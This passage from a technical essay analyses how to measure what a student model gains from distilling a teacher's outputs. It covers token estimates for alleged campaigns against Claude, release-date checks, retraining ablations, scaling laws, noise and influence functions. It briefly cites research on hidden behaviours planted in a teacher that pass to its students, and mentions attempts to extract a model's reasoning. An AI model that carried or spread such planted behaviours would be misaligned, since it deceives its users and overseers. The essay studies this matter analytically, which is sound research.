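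16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

or, in Lambert's rounder figures, 150 to 400 billion. Olmo 3's SFT dataset had 20 billion. Lambert thinks that a developer could reasonably use ten times as much as Olmo did, and that Claude's outputs in this quantity could meaningfully improve a model's later training.

Under the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, or 8% to 19% of Olmo 3's SFT data. In February, Lambert expected this to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, and suspected that a small team was experimenting without much of the company knowing. The 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in September would come to between 121 and 303 billion tokens, close to the range for Moonshot and MiniMax combined, so Lambert's conclusion that the effect would be negligible does not hold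 for the larger figure.

The weak point of this estimate is the assumed number of tokens per exchange. The assumption is reasonable for long reasoning traces, since 20 billion tokens across Olmo 3 Think's 2.25 million SFT examples would be about 9,000 each. It is less safe for agents, which were the main target of the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns. An agent's request usually includes the whole session so far, so an exchange of 20,000 tokens may contain only a few hundred new tokens from Claude. With 1,000 new tokens per exchange, the February total for the two companies falls to 16 billion, slightly less than Olmo 3's SFT set.

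Lambert's assumption gives 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens for Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, or between a quarter and two-thirds of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens. That is far too much for any ordinary SFT set. Either the exchanges were much shorter than he assumed or Alibaba trained on only a small part of them.

### Why the dose doesn't give the effect

Even an exact token count would be a poor guide to how much the student gained, and Lambert himself calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact".

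Much of what a developer collects is never used to train the student. Developers filter replies for quality, and a lot of distillation consists of processing existing data, which uses many of the teacher's tokens to produce a few good ones. Some requests are only tests, as when one developer sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each trying a different trick for extracting its reasoning, and most of them failed. When DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, whole exchanges may have given the student only a score.

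Anthropic identifies distillation partly by its repetitiveness. Variations on one prompt arrive tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Because the prompts are so similar, the last thousand replies probably teach the student much less than the first thousand.

The teacher's outputs may also be a poor fit for the student. Lambert says researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse, as Qwen3 32B's did when the Olmo team used them for further fine-tuning. Providers now try to cause this. In September 2026 the three US agencies advised American companies to alter their replies subtly when they suspect distillation. Anthropic said in October, according to EconoTimes, that its safeguards had left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to harvest. An exchange from late 2026 may therefore help a student much less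 than one from February, though each would be counted as one exchange in a log.

A small number of outputs can also improve a student considerably. Lambert notes that a developer without a full training pipeline for some skill can get a massive boost from a little of the best model's data. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that distillation can bring significant gains in agentic work, coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That makes a large contribution plausible, but Anthropic chose the student and data for those experiments, so they can't show what Alibaba gained. The agencies infer from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese development, but they need more evidence than the counts to support that.

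### Checking the dates

A student can't have learned from outputs that didn't exist when its developer trained it, so comparing release dates is an easy test that needs no access to anyone's data. Competitors normally can't query the teacher before its public release, though testers occasionally get early access. The student's training must have ended by its own release, and probably ended weeks earlier.

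The NSA, CISA and FBI allege in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that DeepSeek distilled data from twelve named models "to train their R1 and V3 models". They date the alleged distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The table compares the twelve models' release dates with those of V3, R1 and their later versions.

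| Teacher, as the agencies list it | Public release | Next release of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4 Mini | July 2024 if GPT-4o mini, April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini | V3 or R1-0528 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| GPT-4 Nano | April 2025 if GPT-4.1 nano | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
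| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | R1-0528, six days later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

At least eight of the twelve models came out after the original R1, or nine if "GPT-4 Nano" means GPT-4.1 nano. Those models can't have contributed to the original V3 and R1, which DeepSeek released in the winter of 2024–25. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a mini model were available in time.

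The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, since DeepSeek kept those names through several updates. Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews came out early enough to help train R1-0528. Claude Sonnet 4 could have helped only in theory, because it came out six days before R1-0528, which left very little time to collect data, filter it and train on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed only if "V3" includes V3.2, which DeepSeek released in December 2025. But this reading conflicts with the agencies' own dates, because they say the campaign ended in "mid-2025", and Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out in August or September of that year. Grok 4 is a borderline case.

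The period may be wrong, or the list may cover every American model that DeepSeek is known to have queried, whether or not it trained on the replies. The agencies don't match each teacher to a version of the student, or give the dates and number of queries. They also describe R1 as "released in early 2025", which suggests they mean the original. DeepSeek may still have distilled American models, but nobody can use the list as it stands to explain the original R1's results, such as its score of 79.8 on the 2024 AIME.

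The claim about MiniMax has the same problem. The agencies say MiniMax distilled Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, in late 2025 to improve M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Gemini 3 Pro's outputs could only have gone into a successor such as M2.1. By contrast, the agencies' claim that Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 fits the release dates, because GPT-4o was over a year old when K2 came out.

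Anthropic's count for Alibaba needs a similar check. Anthropic says that Claude's reasoning went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Any version that Alibaba had finished by the end of April 2026 can't have been trained on the 151 million exchanges counted from May to July, though it might have been trained on earlier ones.

Timing can strengthen the evidence for exposure. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, which strongly suggests that it wanted the newest model's outputs for current work. Even so, the right order of events only makes a contribution possible, since GPT-4 also came out before thousands of models that learned nothing from it.

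### Teacher text on the open web

DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), states that the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that DeepSeek added no synthetic data. It acknowledges that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have acquired knowledge indirectly. It says DeepSeek did not deliberately include OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of pretraining.

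"Significant" could describe very different amounts of text in a dataset of 14.8 trillion tokens. If OpenAI's models had written just 0.1% of it (an invented figure), that would be nearly 15 billion tokens, or about three-quarters of Olmo 3's SFT set. Accidental exposure could therefore involve as many tokens as deliberate distillation, though tokens scattered through pretraining probably contribute less to the student's capabilities than the same number in carefully chosen SFT examples.

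This exposure matters because R1's reasoning developed from the base model's. In the first experiment, DeepSeek trained V3-Base with reinforcement learning alone, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Reinforcement learning can build only on correct attempts, as Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the paper's reviewers, explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. V3-Base was a good guesser, and the article notes that outputs from OpenAI's or other companies' models in its web data might be part of the reason. Guo and colleagues say the base model could produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then pick out, because its pretraining data contained a large volume of worked reasoning.

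Release dates limit what that reasoning could have been. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and hid its full reasoning from users. V3 came out three months later, so the web pages in its training data could have contained few, if any, of o1's long traces, though they could have contained many shorter worked answers from GPT-4 and its predecessors.

DeepSeek also told the paper's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Lewis Tunstall, another reviewer, could not be completely sure of this, but thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's method probably worked without such examples. DeepSeek's denial covers only reasoning examples, and the statement about synthetic data covers only the base model. Neither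 rules out another company's model as a source of the non-reasoning data that R1 reused from V3's SFT set.

This makes "no teacher" hard to define. If an investigator retrains a student from V3-Base without any deliberately distilled data, V3-Base may already contain some of what OpenAI's models could teach, so the experiment measures only what the distilled data add. If the distilled data overlap with what V3-Base already contains, the result will understate the teacher's total contribution. The result could also overstate it, if the web text taught the student just enough to benefit from the distilled data.

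This baseline is the right one for a government considering whether to block a developer's access to an API, because the developer would still have the web. It is the wrong one for estimating how much the student owes to OpenAI's models altogether, but the alternatives are difficult. Removing machine-written text from trillions of tokens would require a reliable way to recognise it. Using only pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would remove most of it, but would also remove everything people have written since, including documentation for newer software. A student trained on the older pages might do worse for that reason alone, and in a simple comparison this would look like an effect of removing the teacher's outputs.

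## Retraining the student without the teacher's data

Once investigators know which training data came from the teacher, they can measure the teacher's contribution directly by retraining the student without those data. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so other methods try to predict its result with less, and researchers test those predictions against actual retraining. Choices in the experiment's design can make a large contribution appear small or negative.

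### The versions to compare

The strongest design trains the same base model in three ways. In the earlier example, measuring teacher A's contribution would require one version trained on A's and B's data, another on B's data alone, and a third on B's data plus the best available substitute for A's. Suppose they score 72, 68 and 71, respectively (the last figure is made up too). A's data adds 4 points over B's data alone, but the developer would lose only 1 point by switching to the substitute. The other 3 points don't depend on A in particular, because the substitute also provides them.

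All three versions should use the same amount of computing, but this is hard to arrange without A's data. A student that trains for fewer steps may do worse for that reason alone, and if it repeats B's data to fill the gap, it learns less from each repeat. It's safest to try both and report the range of results. Each version also needs its own tuning of settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model), because settings tuned on A's data would put the other versions at a disadvantage.

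Equal numbers of examples don't mean equal computing either. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, point out that reasoning traces are 5 to 20 times longer than ordinary responses, so a developer could use the same computing to train a larger model on ordinary responses instead. They had a single teacher respond to the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. For a given amount of computing, training on traces was the better choice only on open-ended tasks and only for students with at least 7 billion parameters.

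The teacher also uses computing power. In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), researchers count the energy used at each stage of distillation and train the same students on a dataset's original labels as a no-teacher control. When measuring what a developer gained from a competitor's model, it makes sense to exclude the cost of building that model, which the developer never paid, and include the price of querying it.

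Comparing the student only with its base model can overstate what it gained from the teacher, because training without the teacher's data may also raise its score. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small base model, on reasoning traces from three commercial models and, as a control, on questions and answers alone. It averaged the results over three seeds, which fix random choices in training such as the order of the examples. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the base model scored 1.0%, the control 11.3%, and the version trained on Gemini 3 Flash Preview's traces 12.1%. Gemini's traces seem to add 11 points over the base model, but they add less than 1 point over the control.

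On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the three trace-trained versions scored between 52% and 55%, far above the base model's 0.8% and the question-and-answer version's 3.4%. A developer might get much of this gain without a commercial teacher. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning alone raised the same base model's GSM8K score from 0.8% to 40.7%. The two experiments used different training questions, so subtracting one score from the other would be unsafe, but the base model's score clearly underestimates what a developer could achieve without a teacher.

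### Removing the data at the right stage

A teacher's data affect what the student learns afterwards, so investigators have to return to the stage where the data entered and rerun every later stage. Olmo 3's mid-training data included traces from GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. To measure what those traces contributed to the finished model, investigators would repeat mid-training without them, then redo supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B's traces entered later, in Think's supervised fine-tuning data. Because Olmo 3.1 Instruct started from Think, deleting QwQ's text from Instruct's own training set would leave most of QwQ's influence in place. The new student also has to generate its own attempts during reinforcement learning, for the reasons Rege gives.

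Measuring a teacher's contribution before the student has finished training can give a result with the wrong sign. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on verified responses from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and left another copy unchanged. The trained copy averaged 37.8 on a set of benchmarks and the unchanged copy 36.5, so the teacher seemed to contribute 1.3 points. Both copies then went through reinforcement learning, after which the copy trained on the teacher's responses reached 47.5 and the other reached 51.9. The teacher's contribution to the final model was therefore −4.4 points.

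The researchers also used the same teacher in a different way. A third copy wrote its own text and learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next token. After reinforcement learning, this copy had the highest average of the three. An estimate of a teacher's contribution therefore has to specify the training method as well as the teacher. (This method isn't available through an ordinary text API.)

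### Distillation against reinforcement learning

The best-known comparison is in *DeepSeek-R1*, which DeepSeek released in January 2025 and *Nature* published that September. DeepSeek fine-tuned one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-32B for two to three passes over 800,000 examples generated with R1. It trained another copy of the same model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science questions for more than 10,000 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of over 5 million attempts.

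| Test | Taught by R1 | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2 | 40.2 |

DeepSeek concluded that a small model trained with reinforcement learning may need enormous computing power and still not match distillation. The result is good evidence that R1's examples improved this base model more than DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning run did. It doesn't show how much a developer would lose without R1, because a developer with R1's examples could train on them and then add reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did not train such a model, though it expected the extra stage to raise the scores substantially.

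Like V3-Base, this base model might have been pretrained on another model's reasoning. To check that reinforcement learning works without such data, DeepSeek repeated it on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The release date rules out traces from OpenAI's reasoning models as the explanation, but not answers from ordinary chatbots.

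Javaheri and colleagues found the opposite ordering. They compared distillation and reinforcement learning on the same questions, using eight base models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. For distillation, a teacher, usually Qwen2.5-14B after reinforcement learning, wrote one trace for each question, and the student made a single pass over the traces. Reinforcement learning produced the higher average score across GSM8K and two sets of harder problems for seven of the eight models. The gap was small for Qwen2.5-7B (82.2 versus 80.1) and much larger for Llama-3.1-8B (64.7 versus 36.6).

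The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where distillation scored higher, 84.7 to 79.3. This base model tends to answer by writing Python code and making up the code's output. It often reaches the right answer that way, so reinforcement learning rewarded the habit. The teacher's traces contained no code, and distillation removed the habit.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain the conflict:

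- **The teacher.** R1 has 671 billion parameters and is far stronger than a 32B student. The 14B teacher had gone through the same kind of reinforcement learning as the students it was competing with, so it had less to offer them.
- **The amount of data.** DeepSeek's student saw 800,000 examples, while Javaheri and colleagues used roughly 8,000 in at least some of their runs. They did try more passes and more traces per question on their smallest model, without any real benefit, but those traces came from weak teachers and covered the same questions.
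- **The length of the answers.** Javaheri and colleagues cut off answers at 2,048 tokens in their tests. DeepSeek allowed 32,768, and R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning on a set of contest problems. A student that learns to reason at R1's length would often run out of room under the shorter limit.
- **The difficulty of the tests.** DeepSeek's largest gap was on the AIME. On MATH-500, the only test common to both experiments, its gap was under 3 points.

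One of Javaheri and colleagues' checks supports the point about length. When they replaced the usual teacher of Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3-14B, a newer reasoning model, the student's average fell from 80.1 to 54.4. Its GSM8K score dropped by less than 6 points, but its MATH-500 score fell by about half, from 75.4 to 38.2. We would expect this if the student had learned to write long solutions and the limit cut off its solutions to hard problems, although they don't test that explanation.

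The quality of the reinforcement learning matters at least as much. Javaheri and colleagues also compared a 32B student trained on R1's outputs, apparently the one DeepSeek released, with two models that other researchers had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning. The R1 student averaged 91.4, DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B averaged 93.6, and a model from a project called SimpleRL-Zoo averaged 85.1, probably because its training questions were too easy. R1's advantage over reinforcement learning on these tests is therefore either −2.2 or +6.3 points, depending on which of the two models is used for comparison.

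Neither experiment's headline comparison gives the teacher's contribution to a developer who would do reinforcement learning anyway. For that, the version with distillation followed by reinforcement learning should be compared with reinforcement learning alone. Javaheri and colleagues trained both versions of their five smallest models:

| Base model | Untrained | Distilled | RL only | Distilled, then RL | Apparent contribution before RL | Contribution after RL |
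|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 | 11.5 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 | 26.6 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 | 17.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

The three Qwen students learned nearly everything through reinforcement learning that they had learned from the teacher, so the teacher's contribution almost disappeared. The remaining differences of half a point may be just noise, since Javaheri and colleagues report two different averages for the 1.5B model trained by reinforcement learning, 64.6 and 62.0. For Gemma, the teacher's contribution more than doubled. The versions with both stages also had more training, so a longer run of reinforcement learning might have narrowed the gap.

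Javaheri and colleagues attribute the gains from combining the two methods to how each one changes a model's probabilities. Distillation penalises the student heavily for giving a low probability to anything the teacher wrote. The student therefore spreads its probability over many approaches, including some it carries out badly. Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on approaches that already succeed. In their tests, reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a single attempt more than distillation did, while distillation did more to raise the chance that at least one of up to 128 attempts was right. A distilled student therefore gives reinforcement learning more successes to build on.

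### Swapping one teacher for another

A teacher swap keeps the questions and the training recipe but uses a different model to write the responses. It measures how the two teachers' effects on the student differ, but not the effect they have in common.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to build the dataset that the Olmo team later reused. In each one they changed a single ingredient, produced 31,600 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. They scored the students on eight mathematics, coding and science tests. The two teacher swaps gave these averages, with standard errors of about half a point:

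| Teacher | Student trained on coding questions | Student trained on mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 30.6 |

A teacher's own scores are a poor guide to its contribution. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 is the stronger model, scoring 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian entrance exam. Guha and colleagues had also used R1 as the teacher while choosing their questions, which should have favoured R1. One possible reason is that QwQ and the student both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so QwQ's style may have been easier for the student to learn.

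The starting model averages about 31 on the same eight tests, so Phi-4's traces contributed nothing or did slight harm, at least with this recipe. The choice of questions also mattered. When R1 wrote all the answers, students trained on the best and worst sources of coding questions scored 17 points apart, a much larger gap than the one between R1 and QwQ as teachers. If a teacher also wrote or selected the questions, replacing only the responses will not measure that part of its contribution.

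Swapping teachers isolates the teacher's effect only if nothing else changes. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* also includes gpt-oss-120b, a much larger teacher than the two 8B models described earlier. Its student was the best of the three at classification, scoring 66.3 compared with 55.3 and 57.8, but scored 4 points lower than the reasoning teacher's student on summaries. The large teacher was run through a commercial service that also added synthetic data, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference is due to the teacher.

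The student's starting point matters too. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) runs a larger set of swaps and uses five base models as students rather than chat models, partly because a chat model's earlier training may overlap with what the new teacher would teach. Guha and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model, so their swaps may understate how much a base model would gain from each teacher.

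### Changing the traces but not the answers

An experiment can separate the effect of a teacher's reasoning from the effect of its answers. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) started with 5,000 examples of Claude Fable 5 working as a coding agent. One copy of Qwen3.5-9B-Base was trained on Fable 5's reasoning and answers. Another was trained on the same answers, but with reasoning written by a Qwen model that Wang had trained to start from an answer and produce reasoning for it in the Qwen family's style. The student trained on Fable 5's own reasoning scored 64.6 on HumanEval+ and 52.4 on MBPP+, two programming tests. The student trained on the rewritten reasoning scored 68.3 and 59.5.

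In this comparison, the student did better with a cheaper model's reconstruction of the reasoning than with Fable 5's own. That doesn't make Fable 5's contribution negative, because the reconstruction started from Fable 5's answers and could draw on whatever they revealed about the solution. When Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model in the Qwen family, supplied both reasoning and answers, the student scored only 47.0 and 24.6. These drops of 21 and 35 points can't be attributed to the change in answers alone, because the reasoning had changed as well. Even the Qwen-only version kept Fable 5's earlier steps in each coding session as context.

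Wang trained each version only once, and the scores varied widely during training. The student trained on Fable 5's reasoning reached 66.5 on HumanEval+ after 600 steps, fell to 33.5 after 1,200 and ended at 64.6. If training had stopped at step 600, Fable 5's reasoning would have led by 10 points. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the final gap of 3.7 points is six problems. The result on MBPP+ is more convincing because the rewritten reasoning led at all five checkpoints, although its lead ranged from 2 to 15 points.

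Rewriting doesn't always help. *Compress-Distill* (2026) used other models to shorten a teacher's traces, and the original traces produced the more accurate student in every combination tested. With Qwen3.5-9B as the student, accuracy was 86.6% with the original traces and 83.4% and 81.7% with two compressed versions. The two results are compatible, since Wang's method is meant to produce a full derivation in a familiar style, while compression removes some of the reasoning. If an investigator substitutes rewritten traces for a teacher's, the answer will therefore probably depend on which model rewrote them and how.

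### Predicting a large run from small ones

Training three versions of a model like Olmo 3's 32B Think from scratch, with five seeds each, would take about 21 million GPU-hours, 15 times as much as the original training run. Investigators will usually have to retrain small models instead and extrapolate.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, provide a formula for doing so. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Their outcome is cross-entropy, which measures how improbable a model finds the next token on average, so lower is better. The student's cross-entropy, *L*ₛ, is

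*L*ₛ = *L*ₜ + *L*ₜ^(−*c*₀) · [1 + (*L*ₜ / (*d*₁*L*₀))^(1/*f*₁)]^(−*c*₁*f*₁) · (*a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β)^γ

*N* is the number of parameters in the student, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *L*ₜ is the teacher's cross-entropy, and *L*₀ is the cross-entropy the same student would reach if it trained on *D* tokens without a teacher. The remaining letters are constants that the researchers fit to their experiments. *L*₀ comes from a similar formula for training without a teacher, so the teacher's predicted contribution is *L*₀ − *L*ₛ.

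The last bracket shrinks as the student grows and trains for longer, which brings the student closer to the teacher. The middle bracket compares the teacher's ability with the student's to account for the "capacity gap", in which improving the teacher eventually makes the student worse because the student can no longer imitate it well. The teacher's size and training data don't appear separately because Busbridge and colleagues found that they affect the student only through *L*ₜ.

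According to the formula, a teacher helps most when the student has a modest amount of data. With enough tokens, ordinary training overtakes distillation, though larger students need more tokens to reach that point. A teacher's contribution measured at 10 billion tokens can therefore shrink or become negative at 500 billion, even with the same teacher and student.

The formula predicts cross-entropy to within about 1%, including for models somewhat stronger than those used to fit it. But the contribution is the difference between two predictions, so a 1% error in either can be large relative to it. If *L*₀ is 2.33 and *L*ₛ is 2.30 (invented figures), the contribution is 0.03, while a 1% error in either prediction is 0.023.

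The formula can't safely be applied to most of the disputed cases. An outsider usually can't calculate a closed model's cross-entropy, since that requires its token probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues' students also learned from the teacher's full probabilities, whereas API customers normally get only text. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) studies how a hidden behaviour planted in a teacher passes to its students. It found that training on text alone reproduced 77% of the effect of full distillation in one condition and 49% in another. A planted behaviour isn't a capability, but the difference suggests that no single correction will convert results for probabilities into results for text. The formula also covers only pretraining on web pages, without later fine-tuning on reasoning traces or reinforcement learning.

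Small runs can also miss abilities that appear only at larger scale. Early in R1's development, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and got no meaningful improvement on the AIME, but models with 32 billion or more parameters improved substantially. Anyone extrapolating from the small models would have concluded that a developer needs a teacher, and greatly overestimated the teacher's contribution to a large student.

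Extrapolation is more reasonable when the increase in scale is small and the recipe stays the same. Guha and colleagues compared successive recipes on datasets of 316 to 31,600 examples before producing the final dataset of 1.2 million. Scores in mathematics and coding rose fairly steadily with the amount of data, but the trend in science was less clear. A sensible precaution is to train every version at several sizes and predict the result at the largest size before running it. If that prediction fails, there is little reason to trust a prediction for a model ten times larger.

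### How large a difference could be noise

The 2024 AIME has 30 questions. If a student gets half of them right, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance error) is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091

or about 9 points. If we treat two students' scores as independent, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times as large, or about 13 points. Two equally good students could easily differ by 20 points on one attempt at the test.

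This calculation lumps together the choice of questions and the chance in each answer, and it leaves out the luck of training. When two versions of a student answer the same questions, the general difficulty of the questions cancels out, which helps. With *Q* questions, *K* answers to each and *R* training runs per version, the standard error of the difference is roughly

√( *v*₁/*Q* + 2*v*₂/(*QKR*) + 2*v*₃/*R* )

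Here *v*₁ is the variance of the teacher's effect across questions, *v*₂ is the variance of a single answer to a given question, and *v*₃ is the variance between training runs that differ only in their seeds. Suppose that the teacher's effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, that the student solves half the questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and that training runs have a standard deviation of 3 points. Then *v*₁ = 0.04, *v*₂ = 0.09 and *v*₃ = 0.0009.

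| Questions | Answers per question | Training runs per version | Standard error of the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 9.6 |
| 30 | 64 | 1 | 5.7 |
| 30 | 64 | 5 | 4.1 |
| 300 | 64 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 300 | 64 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 300 | 64 | 10 | 1.8 |

Asking each question 64 times removes almost all the randomness of single answers, but we can only learn whether the teacher would help as much on other questions by adding more of them. Once the test is long enough, most of the remaining error comes from chance differences between training runs, and only more runs can reduce it. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so with 300 questions, teacher A's 4-point effect wouldn't be clearly different from zero with five runs per version, but it would be with ten.

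DeepSeek averaged scores over 64 answers to each AIME question, so on these assumptions the standard error of its comparison would be about 6 points. The 25.6-point gap between its two students on AIME is far too large to be noise, though the 2.7-point gap on MATH-500 could well be noise.

Published error bars often cover only some of this variation. Li and colleagues calculated the intervals for their MuSiQue students by resampling the 1,000 test questions, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs. *Inherited or Learned?* shows how large the omitted variation can be. For students based on Llama, the researchers measured the effect of training on the teacher's text with three seeds, which governed how they planted the behaviour in the teacher. The effects were 0.038, 0.050 and 0.146. The 95% intervals were 0.007 to 0.068 for the smallest effect and 0.089 to 0.205 for the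 largest, so a researcher who had used only one of those two seeds would have ruled out the result from the other.

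## Estimating the effect without retraining: influence functions and related methods

Retraining Olmo 3's 32B Think model takes over a million GPU-hours, and a developer with several teacher models would need to retrain many times. Data attribution methods instead use the existing model to calculate how it would have differed if its training data had been slightly different. Most build on the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

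### From one example to a change in behaviour

Let θ stand for all of a model's parameters, and let *L*(*z*, θ) be the loss on a training example *z*, which is high when the model predicts *z* badly. Training on *N* examples looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss:

*J*(θ) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *L*(*z*ᵢ, θ)

The best parameters, θ̂, minimize the average loss *J*, so the gradient of *J* (the list of its slopes, one for each parameter) is zero at θ̂: ∇*J*(θ̂) = 0.

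Now give one example, *z*ₘ, a small extra weight ε. The new best parameters, θ̂(ε), minimise *J*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*ₘ, θ), so the gradient of this sum must be zero:

∇*J*(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇*L*(*z*ₘ, θ̂(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

*H* · dθ̂/dε + ∇*L*(*z*ₘ, θ̂) = 0, and therefore dθ̂/dε = −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*ₘ, θ̂)

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *J*, which describes how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters move away from θ̂. The vector −∇*L* is the direction in which the example pulls the parameters. Multiplying it by *H*⁻¹ shrinks the pull in directions where the average loss curves sharply, because moving the parameters that way would quickly raise the loss on the other examples. The same pull moves the parameters much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

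The last step turns the shift in parameters into a change in some behaviour *f*(θ), such as the log-probability that the model gives to a correct solution. By the chain rule,

d*f*/dε = −∇*f*(θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*ₘ, θ̂)

The ᵀ turns ∇*f* on its side, so that the multiplication pairs up the entries of the two lists and adds the products. Each example has a weight of 1/*N* in the original average, so removing *z*ₘ means setting ε to −1/*N*. The predicted change in behaviour is

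Δ*f* ≈ (1/*N*) ∇*f*(θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*ₘ, θ̂)

Everything on the right-hand side comes from the existing model, so there is no retraining. The formula is approximate because it uses the rate of change at ε = 0 for the whole step to −1/*N*, although the rate may change along the way.

### Four numbers by hand

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, which is its guess for every number in the training data. The data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss is ½(*z* − θ)², so the best guess is the mean, θ̂ = 4. At θ̂, the gradient for an example *z* is 4 − *z*, and the Hessian is 1. If the behaviour *f* is the guess itself, ∇*f* is also 1, and removing *z* should change the guess by (4 − *z*)/4.

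The predicted change from removing the 10 is −1.5, which would lower the guess from 4 to 2.5, but the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The predicted change from removing only the 3 is +0.25. Predictions for single examples add up, so the predicted change from removing both is −1.25, which would lower the guess to 2.75. The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the error has grown from 0.5 to 1.25.

The formula also gets the direction of the second step wrong. It predicts that removing the 3 as well as the 10 raises the guess from 2.5 to 2.75, but the guess actually falls from 2 to 1.5. The 3 is below the original mean but above the mean of the examples left after the 10 is removed. The formula cannot account for this change because it scores each example against the original model.

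In this model the true change is *N*/(*N* − *m*) times the predicted one, where *m* is the number of examples removed. Each example makes the guess harder to move, and the formula still includes that effect for the removed examples. The error would be negligible for one example among Think's 2.25 million. The true effect would be twice the prediction for a teacher that wrote half the training data, and ten times the prediction for one that wrote 90%.

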